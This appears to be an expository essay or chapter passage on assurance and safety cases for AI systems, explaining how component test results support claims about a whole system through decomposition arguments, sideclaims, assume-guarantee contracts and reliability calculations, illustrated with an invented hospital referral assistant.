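# Component Tests as Evidence That a Whole AI System Will Work Reliably

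## What an assurance case is and where component tests enter it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. The property may be safety, security, reliability or another that matters to the system's users; a case for safety is called a safety case. Developers write assurance cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways, medical devices and, more recently, AI systems, and a regulator or other reviewer usually examines the case before the system goes into service. The top-level claim is about the whole system operating in its real surroundings, but much of the evidence comes from component tests, which examine one part (a sensor, a filter, a software module, a trained model) in isolation. Even if every part passes its tests, any conclusion about the whole system in use requires a further premise connecting the test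 results to the whole, and the author must state that premise in the assurance case.

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in the years after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, with a legal duty from 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should control it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry too. Reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Early safety cases were narratives. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design with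 a computer-based shutdown system, and the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the goals. Structured cases of this kind spread to defence, railways, cars and medical devices, and the University of York later published a method for autonomous systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to about 2024.

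### A small case, written out

In an invented example, a hospital receives letters in which family doctors ask a specialist to see a patient, and somebody must decide how soon each patient needs an appointment. A system called the referral assistant does the first sorting. Its document reader turns the scanned letter into text. Its record retriever uses the name and patient number in that text to fetch the patient's history from the hospital's files. A language model uses the letter and the history to assign an urgency. A separate program, the checker, reviews the result and sends doubtful cases to a nurse. The booking office acts on the system's output.

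The design is ordinary. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, offers a ready-made argument for systems that combine a learned component with a safety monitor, whose role is roughly that of the checker here.

Rushby divides an assurance case into three elements. The claim is the property somebody wants to establish. The evidence is what is known about the system's design, construction and tested behaviour. The argument is the explanation of why that evidence is enough. A claim can also rest on lower-level claims, which can rest on others in turn, until each line ends in evidence. A small case for the referral assistant might run as follows.

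- Claim: at this hospital, the assistant gives referral letters the urgency that a specialist would give them, reliably enough for everyday use.
  - Argument: the urgency is right if each part does its own job, so one claim about each part is enough.
    - Claim: the document reader reproduces the wording of a letter. Evidence: a test on scanned letters whose wording the testers know.
    - Claim: the record retriever fetches the right patient's history. Evidence: a test on names and numbers that the records office has already matched.
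    - Claim: the language model assigns the right urgency. Evidence: a test on clean text and complete histories that specialists have already sorted.
    - Claim: the checker catches wrong urgencies. Evidence: a test on results in which the testers have planted errors.
  - Assumption: in use, each part receives inputs like those in its test.

The component tests enter at the lowest level, each directly under a claim about one part. They support the top claim only through the line that begins "Argument", which has no test beneath it. This step from claims about parts to a claim about the whole is a decomposition argument, and its author has to justify it by explaining how the parts work together. Rushby distinguishes evidential steps, in which a reviewer decides whether the evidence is strong enough to treat a claim as settled, from reasoning steps, in which the reviewer decides whether settled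 claims together establish a higher one. A reviewer could be right to accept all four component tests and still have no grounds for accepting the reasoning step above them.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Rushby compares defeaters to hazards. Engineers search a system for ways it might do harm, and reviewers can search an argument, step by step, for ways it might be wrong. Suppose all the letters in the document reader's test were typed, but some family doctors write by hand. This would make the assumption at the bottom of the case false without changing the test result.

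Authors usually draw their cases as diagrams in one of two notations. Researchers at the University of York created the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, now publishes its standard. Under SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, the link between a goal and its supporting goals is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence is a "solution" in a circle. Ovals hold assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can support itself. The British consultancy Adelard developed the other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has much the same elements but uses different shapes and reverses the arrows. Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis, because CAE authors often write at length about why a step holds,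 while GSN authors concentrate on the structure of the whole.

A strategy box that reads "argument over the four components" is valid GSN. Its author has asserted that the lower claims suffice for the upper one but, unless a justification accompanies the box, has given no reason. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true. Real cases are also much longer than the one above. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 further documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), so a reviewer could easily miss one unjustified strategy box.

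### Reliability, and what it is relative to

The top claim in the example contains the words "reliably enough". Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1990s handbook on software reliability engineering, gives nearly the same definition for software and identifies failure, time and operating environment as three components of that definition.

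For a system that people call on case by case, the convenient measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen use. A random choice needs a distribution to choose from. That distribution is the operational profile: the inputs and conditions that a system or component meets in use, with their frequencies. Write $Q(x)$ for the share of uses in which the input and conditions are $x$, and $f(x)$ for the probability that the system fails on $x$. The probability of failure on demand is then

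$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\, f(x).$$

For a conventional program, $f(x)$ is often 0 or 1, but for a language model it can lie anywhere between, because the model may give the same letter different urgencies on different runs. If the profile stays the same and failures on successive uses are independent, the reliability over $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$.

In the formula, $f$ is a property of the software, but $p$ depends on where the software is used. The same assistant, with no change to its code, has one $p$ in a hospital where nearly all letters are typed and another where many are handwritten. Testers who run a component test estimate the sum for that component under the $Q$ they chose. Briand (2010), in lecture slides on software reliability, says that anyone who wants to make statements about reliability in the field must test in conditions similar to the field, which means first modelling how people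 will use the software and then drawing test cases at random from the model. This is difficult for a component inside a system. The language model in the referral assistant receives the output of the document reader and the record retriever, including their mistakes, instead of the hospital's original letters, so its operational profile depends on those two programs.

Component figures can also mislead when they leave out a component. Lyu describes a military computing system that was required to have a mean time to failure, the average running time before a failure, of 100 hours. Engineers predicted the reliability of each hardware component, assumed that the software would never fail, and calculated a figure of 125.9 hours, which would have met the requirement. When Lyu added predicted software failure rates for two subsystems, 2.52 failures per hour of execution in each, the figure dropped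 to 11.9 minutes, so the system would have missed the requirement even if the hardware figures were correct. These are all predictions, and the software rates were initial ones that debugging would normally lower.

### Reliability is not safety

Safety concerns harm, and a system can be reliable without being safe, or the reverse. Suppose the hospital's written rules require the assistant to mark as routine every letter that contains none of a list of alarming words, and it does so without a mistake. The assistant is perfectly reliable by its specification, but a patient whose doctor described the warning signs of a stroke in unusual words will have their letter marked as routine and wait for months. Suppose instead that the assistant crashes constantly, and after each crash a nurse sorts all the letters correctly and on time. The assistant is then unreliable, but the patients are safe, although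 the nurse has to spend time sorting.

Leveson (2012) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, which is a property of a system and not of its components. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that accidents can happen when no component has failed, because working components can interact in unsafe ways. Rushby reported in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software, but that investigators had traced some to faulty requirements that the software implemented correctly.

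Testers of a component compare its outputs with a specification or an answer key, so they can count only departures from it as failures. Defining "failure" to include every harmful outcome would close the gap between failure and harm on paper, but it would not change what these testers can count.

### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence for a claim about the integrated system is more direct the closer its source is to that system. The table lists kinds of evidence from least to most direct.

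| Kind of evidence | What people observe | What remains unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility judgement: an expert opinion that available or foreseeable technology is enough to build the system | The experts' opinions and their reasons | All behaviour of the system, which need not exist yet |
| Component test | One part's outputs on inputs that the testers chose | What the other parts do to its inputs and with its outputs |
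| Integration test | Some of the parts exchanging data | The parts left out, and the effects on the world |
| End-to-end test | The integrated system, from real inputs to final effects, over a limited number of trials | Rare inputs, and conditions that arise only later |
| Field record | The system in actual use | Failures that nobody notices, and how a changed version would behave |

At the hospital, a feasibility judgement might come from a panel of doctors and engineers who agree that current language models can sort referrals. An integration test that joins the document reader to the record retriever can reveal whether one misread digit in a patient number brings up another patient's history, which neither part's own test could show. In an end-to-end test, testers feed in scanned letters and check which patients get the early appointments. If a patient wrongly marked as routine gives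 up waiting and goes to another hospital, even the first hospital's field record may not show the mistake.

The order reflects how direct each kind of evidence is, not how much weight it deserves. A test of the document reader on many thousands of letters may be excellent evidence about the document reader, while an end-to-end test on a dozen letters is poor evidence about anything rare. A field record can also become less direct. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI applications often depend on models from outside suppliers, who may change them without notice. If the supplier of the assistant's language model replaced it in the spring, last winter's record describes a different system. The paper sorts evidence into seven families that can overlap, including expert judgement and field data. It seems right to let the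 five kinds here overlap too, since someone has to judge what any test result means.

The table covers only observations of behaviour and forecasts of what people can build, so it omits evidence about how people designed the system, such as hazard analyses and design reviews. Feakins and colleagues consider this evidence very important. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they did not crash in tests. They also object to safety cases that treat one stage of an AI model's development, such as its initial training, separately from the others, because the stages affect one another.

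More direct evidence also takes longer to get. Experts can judge feasibility before anyone has written code, and testers can examine the document reader while the other components are unfinished. End-to-end tests require the complete assistant, and a field record exists only after patients have depended on it. The hospital must decide whether to switch the assistant on before it has its own field record, and often after few end-to-end trials. Most of what it knows may concern the components, and the decision then rests heavily on the one claim in the case that no test supports.

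## Arguing from the parts to the whole

The decomposition argument in the hospital's case is simply that the urgency is right if each part does its job. A reviewer can hardly agree or disagree with this until the author spells out the assertion behind it. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's stricter way of writing assurance cases, includes a separate place for that assertion.

The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), restricts arguments to five kinds of building block, and its developers have since added a sixth. A decomposition block splits a claim into several smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe its contents: a parent claim, the subclaims that support it, the step between them and a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step is sound. Write $S$ for the claim about the whole assistant,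 $C_1$ to $C_4$ for the claims about its four parts and $W$ for the sideclaim. The block then asserts

$$W \rightarrow \big((C_1 \land C_2 \land C_3 \land C_4) \rightarrow S\big).$$

If the sideclaim $W$ is true, the four component claims together establish the system claim. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that $W$ could logically be a fifth premise. They keep it separate because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt, and reviewers examine them better when they are stated separately.

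### What the sideclaim has to cover

For the referral assistant, the sideclaim might read: "The urgency of a letter depends on nothing except these four jobs and the exchange of data between the parts, and that exchange introduces no errors." This is easier to challenge than the original line. Suppose a family doctor writes a letter describing a patient's headaches, then a second letter a week later that mentions only that the patient's vision is now blurred. The first letter is still in the queue, so it is not in the hospital's files. The document reader copies the second letter correctly, the retriever fetches everything on file, the language model sensibly rates blurred vision alone as fairly low urgency, and the checker finds nothing wrong with that rating. A specialist who had read both letters would want to see the patient much sooner. Every part worked correctly, but none was designed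 to connect letters about the same patient, so the sideclaim is false.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar mistake in arguments over hazards. An author addressing two hazards may write a subclaim for each and overlook the case in which both occur together. That case needs a third subclaim, and there may be a fourth for a hazard that recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. Their sideclaim for such a step is the question "are these disjoint and complete?" Authors who divide a system into components can make the same omission. If they make separate claims about the reader's mistakes and the model's mistakes, they leave out the letters on which both go wrong.

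Reviewers look for defeaters of the sideclaim as they would for any other claim. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. The doctor's two letters rebut the sideclaim. If the hospital had never run the parts together, that would undercut it. Assurance 2.0 asks authors to search deliberately for both kinds to guard against confirmation bias. The case is finished only when they have answered every defeater or shown that the doubt it leaves poses negligible risk.

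In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon questions whether formalising these arguments improves them at all, or enough to be worthwhile, and warns that it could limit who can follow them. The objection has less force against a sideclaim in plain English like the one above, which a doctor could read and refute.

### Contracts and modular cases

The sideclaim includes the exchange of data between parts, and engineers can break that portion down further with assume-guarantee contracts. An assume-guarantee contract is a statement of what a component promises, provided that its surroundings meet listed conditions. One for the record retriever could look like this:

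- Assumption 1: the text it receives concerns one patient and contains that patient's number exactly as the doctor wrote it.
- Assumption 2: the hospital's files hold one complete, current record under each patient number.
- Guarantee: the retriever returns the complete history of the patient whom the letter concerns.

Suppose a misread digit in one letter leads the retriever to a stranger's history. This does not violate the retriever's contract. The contract is the conditional $A \rightarrow G$, where $A$ is the assumptions and $G$ is the guarantee, and it is true whenever $A$ is false, as it is here. The retriever's test results are still accurate too, because the testers used numbers that the records office had already matched. But neither the contract nor the test gives any reason to expect the right history for this letter.

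Somebody therefore has to show that $A$ holds. For the first assumption, the evidence must come from the document reader, whose guarantee has to imply what the retriever assumes. Suppose the reader gets 99.8% of characters right, which its testers count as a pass, and patient numbers have eight digits. If errors are independent, the reader gets all eight digits right in $0.998^8$, or about 98.4%, of letters. The first assumption then fails for roughly 16 letters in every thousand, even though both parts passed their tests. To notice the mismatch, someone has to compare the two contracts, because the reader's guarantees only 99.8% of characters and the retriever's assumes the patient number is exactly as the doctor wrote it.

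A designer could have the retriever compare the name with the number and report "no match" when they disagree. The contract then only has to assume that a misread number does not belong to another patient with the same name. This weaker assumption is easier to meet, but the language model will now sometimes receive a letter with no history, and its own contract has to allow for that. False assumptions at the boundary between components have caused real accidents.

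A modular safety case applies the same idea to whole arguments. Tim Kelly developed the approach at York in the early 2000s, partly with Iain Bate, for aircraft computers that run several suppliers' programs on the same hardware. Each component has its own safety case, which lists the claims it supports, the claims it needs from other modules and the context it assumes. A contract between modules records which claim meets which need, and the engineers who integrate the system check that the contexts are consistent. If the hospital replaces its document reader, the retriever's case can stay the same as long as the new reader's case still supports the claim that the retriever's case depends on.

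Bloomfield and Rushby allow an assessor either to expand a separate case in place, like a macro in a program, or to evaluate it once and carry only the result upward, like a subroutine. The second method takes less work, but an assessor who uses it can easily overlook the assumptions behind the result. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) treats the integration of modular cases as a separate topic. Assurance 2.0 also supports reuse through "theories", which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines as templates that authors can fill in for a particular system.

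### Adequate tests that do not add up

Testing that is adequate for each part of a system need not be adequate for the combination. Elaine Weyuker's *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986) proposed eight axioms for any rule for deciding when to stop testing. Her anticomposition axiom states that there are two programs and a set of tests such that the tests are adequate for the first program and the outputs they produce are adequate tests for the second, but the original tests are inadequate for the two programs run in sequence. She argued that a rule violating this axiom would let testers stop once the lowest-level modules had passed, without testing their integration.

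Her own illustration uses a strict rule, under which tests must follow every path through a program. The first program sets $x$ to 0 if $x$ is below 11 and to 1 otherwise. The second sets $x$ to 0 if it is already 0 and to 1 otherwise. The inputs 10 and 11 follow both paths through each program. Run in sequence, the programs have four paths on paper and the two tests follow only two of them. In this example, though, no input could ever follow the missing paths, so the inadequacy conceals no bug. An invented variant, in which the second program also reads an input of its own, does contain one:

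```
first part:    if a = 1 then d ← 0       else d ← 1
second part:   if b = 1 then r ← 10 / d  else r ← d
```

Two tests, one with $a=1, b=0$ and the other with $a=0, b=1$, together follow both paths through each part without an error. But with $a=1, b=1$, the first part sets $d$ to 0 and the second divides by it. The two tests execute every branch of the combined program, so a tester who requires only branch coverage would consider it adequately tested. Weyuker notes that her axiom does not hold for branch coverage, which counts against branch coverage as a rule for integrated software. The number of paths can also grow much faster than the number of tests needed to cover every branch. Ten two-way parts in a row can have 1,024 paths, while two well-chosen tests may cover both sides of every part.

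The inference also fails in the other direction. Weyuker describes a sorting routine inside a larger program that only passes it data already in order. Even thorough tests of the larger program would not test the routine adequately, because they would never give it unsorted data. A good end-to-end result is therefore weak evidence that a component will work when reused elsewhere.

Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, calls Weyuker's two axioms about composition undeniably true but of limited use. Because they have the form "there exist programs such that", they describe the worst case and don't show how often the trouble arises. He also points out that real testers seldom reach full adequacy by any rule. He proposes judging a component's tests by the inputs that the surrounding program can send to it. A rule such as statement coverage sorts those inputs into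 groups, and the tests must include at least one from each group. He proves that a test set can be adequate for a component alone and still fail this standard. The retriever's test would probably fail it, because the correctly matched names and numbers it uses include none of the misread numbers that the document reader will send.

### Fallacies in published safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined whether experienced safety-case writers, who know that parts interact, still argue from the parts to the whole without accounting for those interactions. They found eight public safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument independently, marked apparent errors in reasoning, and then agreed on a combined list.

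| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical distances between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic control for the whole of European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common problem in the case about vertical distances was evidence irrelevant to the claim it was meant to support. For example, the case gave four premises for the claim that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of them showed only that somebody had specified various aspects of the training.

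Fallacious composition appeared in the whole-airspace case. Greenwell and colleagues define it as inferring a property of a system from the properties of its components without considering interactions that might violate that property. The case contained two arguments for the safety of the whole airspace, one of them region by region. Neither covered what happens between regions, as when a controller hands an aircraft to a colleague in the next region. Controllers could follow every rule within each region and still break the rules for the airspace as a whole. Both reviewers flagged both arguments. Greenwell and colleagues class the fallacy as an omission of key evidence, which suggests that an author can often repair it by adding evidence about the interactions.

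The study is small, and two of its three cases were preliminary documents. The reviewers also agreed on surprisingly little. Judging by their totals for the case on vertical distances, only 4 of the 29 items were marked by both reviewers, partly because one of them stopped marking a recurring mistake. They assessed the reasoning, not the safety of the systems, so a fallacy on the list does not mean that aircraft were in danger. The composition fallacy is still one of the better-supported findings, since the reviewers found it separately and the missing subject, handovers, is easy to identify. Because reviews like this need expensive expertise, *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) looks for ways to automate part of the work.

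### How doubt accumulates

A decomposition can be free of fallacies and still leave a lot of doubt at the top. Suppose a claim needs ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and the assessors are 95% confident in each. These percentages are degrees of belief that a claim is true. They are not component reliabilities, which engineers multiply under conditions of their own. If the ten doubts are independent, the assessors' confidence that all ten subclaims are true is

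$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

If the assessors do not know how the doubts are related, they can only add them up:

$$1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.50.$$

The lower figure, 50%, is exact when no two subclaims could be false together, because the ten separate 5% doubts then add up. At the opposite extreme, all ten doubts have a single cause, so the subclaims are either all true or all false, and joint confidence is 95%. Dependence can therefore raise or lower the figure, but without knowledge of the dependence only 50% is guaranteed. Under either formula, the assessors would need about 99.5% confidence in every subclaim to be 95% confident in the parent claim, even before counting their doubt about the sideclaim.

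Researchers have proposed many subtler ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway's NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), examined twelve of them. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which are graphs of linked probabilities. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates disbelief in a claim from lack of evidence, or a related theory. One takes weighted averages. The proposers had mostly supported their techniques with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could and then varied them, keeping the original weights and settings so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. They obtained implausible results from nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could replicate, and one had an example that was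 not suitable for varying.

A common failure was that a calculation hid missing or contrary evidence. For example, in an argument over 21 hazards, full confidence about 20 and none about the last gives an equally weighted average of 95%, although the last hazard may be wholly uncontrolled. Other techniques gave different answers depending on how the analyst happened to divide up the hazards.

Only two of the twelve techniques had any empirical support. In an experiment on one, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. Their ratings typically differed from those the technique calculated by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as the students' own ratings changed when they repeated the task. Graydon and Holloway found this encouraging but noted that the experimenters had used the same data to set up the technique and to assess it. For the other technique, 13 of 21 safety experts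 surveyed agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it does. Graydon and Holloway recommend further validation before anyone uses such numbers in deciding whether to put a critical system into service. A counterexample shows that a technique is untrustworthy in some cases, but not that reviewers do better without it. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique might still beat the alternatives on average, and say that only experiments or historical studies could establish this.

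Those who still want numbers have a practical reason, which is that a regulator who accepts a weaker case should have some idea of how much less confidence it justifies. Rushby (2017) uses the example of DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and only 26 for software at Level D, three levels down. If a case that meets all 71 is compelling, a case that meets 26 must be less so. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make the same argument and add that numbers can show where in a case the doubt is concentrated.

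They also concede part of the criticism. They no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use, because both methods give very low confidence in the top claim of any large case, almost regardless of the argument. They now choose a formula according to why the claim has several subclaims. When two methods check the same thing independently, they multiply the doubts, so 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis (examining the code without running it) leave a doubt of $0.05 \times 0.10$, or 0.5%. When subclaims cover separate situations, they take an average weighted by how much of the risk lies in each. They keep the older formulas for cumulative arguments, such as a claim that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week, which requires monitoring to detect novel attacks within a day and the steps after that to work too.

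Bloomfield and Rushby mention the components of a larger system among the decompositions that an average can suit. If we have 95% confidence in each of the referral assistant's four parts, averaging gives 95% confidence in the whole, multiplying gives about 81%, and subtracting the sum of the four 5% doubts from 100% gives 80%. One of the lower figures seems right, because every letter passes through the whole chain and the case relies on all four claims. The average would be reasonable if each part handled a separate share of the letters.

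Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that their method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Their assessors calculate nothing until they have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters, so a case with no evidence about one hazard should fail before that point. This is a fair answer, but the protection comes from the reviewers rather than the formula. They also support the method with derivations and worked examples, while Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments or historical studies. Whichever formula they use, assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim. In the example of testing and static analysis, 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse enough lowers the total from 99.5% to 89.5%, so nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the sideclaim.

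### Recent proposals for AI components

Learned components make the sideclaim harder to support, because nobody can list all the ways a language model might respond to an unusual input. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose relying on such components as little as possible. They would treat each one as an untrusted black box, check its outputs from outside while the system runs, and build the case around the system and its use. The hospital's argument would then depend much less on the language model and much more on the checker. This helps only if the checker catches the model's mistakes, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking such outputs will often require more AI. They ask for checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor, but their two-page position paper does not show that anyone can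 build one.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Zhao instead tries to automate the composition. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record that lists the property, the measured value, a link to the evidence and the context in which the result holds. The context works much like the assumptions of a contract. Rules then combine the records as developers assemble the system, and a gate blocks any release that doesn't meet a set policy. Zhao's case study is a chatbot that answers questions from documents fetched by a search component. In one step, developers merge 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate, and a weighted average rates the new collection as 92% accurate.

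The average is correct for the collection, but the answers depend on which documents people's questions bring up. If half the answers draw on the new documents, the relevant figure is 87.5%. For two image models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests using the lower score as a conservative value for the pair, but the pair can do worse. If it succeeds only when both models do, and they fail on different images, its score falls to 0.4, because the doubts of 0.2 and 0.4 add up as before. The chatbot counts as truthful when its documents are accurate and its search component finds the relevant ones often enough. This decomposition omits whether the language model reports those documents correctly, which the top claim also requires. Zhao presents the study as an illustrative proof of concept. It shows how software could carry out the rules and enforce a policy, but it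 doesn't compare the combined scores with measurements of an assembled system.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out a larger assurance case, for a simulated copy of UK airspace in which researchers train and test AI air traffic controllers. The top claim is that the copy is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Keane and colleagues define realism to include completeness, meaning that the simulation represents every relevant component. The top claim therefore covers part of what a sideclaim normally would, and a reviewer can ask for evidence of it. They also state where the copy is simplified, for example in the busy lower airspace around London's airports. They do not yet claim to have assured the simulation. So far the case identifies the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet, and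 they have left nesting one case inside another for later work.

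## Calculating system reliability from component reliability

If the component claims include numbers, the decomposition argument becomes a calculation, and its sideclaim has to include assumptions about probabilities. These numbers are reliabilities, not assessors' degrees of belief.

### Parts in series

Parts are in series when the system works only if all of them work. Let $A_i$ be the event that part $i$ does its job on a randomly chosen use. The probability that all $n$ parts do their jobs is

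$$P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1}).$$

This is true of any set of parts. If the parts also fail independently, each factor equals that part's own reliability $r_i$, and the reliability of the system is

$$R = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n.$$

Suppose, in figures invented for the example, that the referral assistant now has a slightly better document reader, which produces an adequate text for 99% of letters. The record retriever fetches the right history for 98%, and the language model assigns the right urgency to 97%. Before the checker looks at anything, the assistant is right on

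$$0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.97 \approx 94.1\%$$

of letters and wrong on about 5.9%. Independence makes little difference to this result. If no letter ever defeats two parts, the failure rates add up to 6% and the assistant is right on 94%. If every letter that defeats the reader or the retriever also defeats the language model, it is right on 97%. The formula is a little pessimistic in another way, since the model might assign the right urgency by luck after reading the wrong patient's history.

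The checker sends doubtful results to a nurse, who we assume for now corrects all of them. If the checker catches 90% of the wrong urgencies, the share of letters with the wrong urgency falls from 5.9% to 0.59%. But the 90% comes from a test with planted errors. Suppose the testers mostly made these by changing the urgency in a correct result, which imitates a mistake by the language model. In the running assistant, about half of the errors begin earlier, in the reader or the retriever, and a history from the wrong patient looks normal to the checker. If it catches 90% of the language model's own errors but only 31% of the earlier ones, it catches 60% overall, and 2.4% of letters still have the wrong urgency. This is four times the share calculated from the test, even though the checker still catches 90% of planted errors.

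Reliability falls much further in long chains. If a task takes 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6%. For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each step needs a success rate of $0.99^{1/100}$, or about 99.99%, which is about a hundredth of the original error rate. Small errors in measuring the success rate per step also cause larger errors in the estimate for the whole task. If the true rate per step is 99.1% instead of 99%, the task succeeds 40.5% of the time. AI agents often work through tasks of this length, though their measured success does not necessarily follow this formula.

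### Branches, loops and recovery

The series formula applies to a system that runs every part once, but most software skips some parts and repeats others. In *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, Cheung (1980) observed that a program with known errors can still give reliable service as long as users' requests don't reach the defective parts. He therefore made the service's reliability depend on how often each component runs as well as how reliable it is.

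Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur (2000), in *How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?*, explain the construction. The program is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that component $i$ hands control to component $j$. Cheung adds two final states, one for correct output and one for failure. Component $i$ works and hands over to $j$ with probability $r_i p_{ij}$, and the run ends in failure with probability $1-r_i$. If $M$ is the matrix whose entries are $r_i p_{ij}$, and runs start at component 1 and finish at component $n$, the reliability is

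$$R = \big[(I-M)^{-1}\big]_{1n}\; r_n.$$

The inverse matrix equals $I + M + M^2 + \cdots$, so the formula adds the probabilities of all successful paths through the program, including the infinitely many that loops create.

Suppose the hospital lets the language model ask the retriever for older records, and it does so after half of its runs, including runs that follow an earlier request. The retriever and the model then run twice per letter on average. Let $s$ be the probability of success from the retriever onwards. Both parts have to work, after which the run either ends or starts the same loop again, so

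$$s = 0.98 \times 0.97 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}s\right).$$

This gives $s \approx 0.906$. With the reader included, the assistant is right on 89.7% of letters instead of 94.1%, even though no component's reliability has changed. A simpler approximation, raising each $r_i$ to the power of that component's expected number of runs, gives 89.5%. Usage can also raise the system's reliability. If there is no loop and half of the letters concern new patients with no history to fetch, the retriever's failures affect only the other half, and the assistant is right on 95.1%.

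The Markov chain ignores what happened in earlier runs, which is a problem in this example. If a misread patient number leads the retriever to a stranger's records, a second request with the same number will lead to the same stranger. If it found the right patient the first time, it will probably do so again. The second run therefore adds less risk than the calculation implies, and the true figure is probably closer to 94.1%. Other models use observed paths. In one by Krishnamurthy and Mathur, which Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues also describe, testers record which components run in each test, multiply the reliabilities of those components, and average the results over the tests. The predictions from paths and from Markov chains differ only when the program contains loops. *Architecture-based approach to reliability assessment of software systems* (Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, 2001)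 also includes the reliability of the interfaces between components among the inputs to such models.

Failure is final in Cheung's chain, but many systems detect and repair some of their mistakes. If a system repairs a share $c$ of the failures at each step, the effective failure rate per step is $(1-c)(1-r)$. For the task of 100 steps at 99% each, repairing half of the failures raises overall success from 36.6% to 60.6%, and repairing 90% of them raises it to 90.5%. Repairing 90% of failures thus has the same effect as making each step fail a tenth as often. But the repair rate is also a component figure, and testers have to measure it on the errors that really occur, as with the checker. Repairs can also fail. If the nurse gets only 95% of the caught letters right, the share of letters with the wrong urgency rises from 0.59% to 0.85%.

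### Why a test score may not transfer

All these formulas use a fixed $r_i$ for each component, but a component's reliability changes with its operational profile. Inside the assistant, the reader and the retriever determine the language model's profile. The series formula requires the model's success rate on letters that the reader and retriever handled adequately. The reader's testers may have accepted a text with a few wrong characters as adequate, while the model's testers used only clean text.

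Suppose 20% of the texts that count as adequate contain small mistakes, and the model gets 85% of those letters right, against 97% of the clean ones. The model's success rate inside the system is then $0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.85$, or 94.6%, and the assistant's falls from 94.1% to 91.8%, even though both components' test results were correct. The clean-text test doesn't measure how the model handles texts with mistakes, so its result is compatible with any success rate inside the system from 77.6%, if the model fails on all of those texts, to 97.6%, if it fails on none. Testers could narrow this range by testing the model on the reader's output, but they would have to repeat the test whenever the hospital changed the reader.

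### From a system target to a component target

Engineers can also start from a reliability target for the whole system and work back to targets for its components. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this for systems that contain a learned classifier. Its main case study is a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables.

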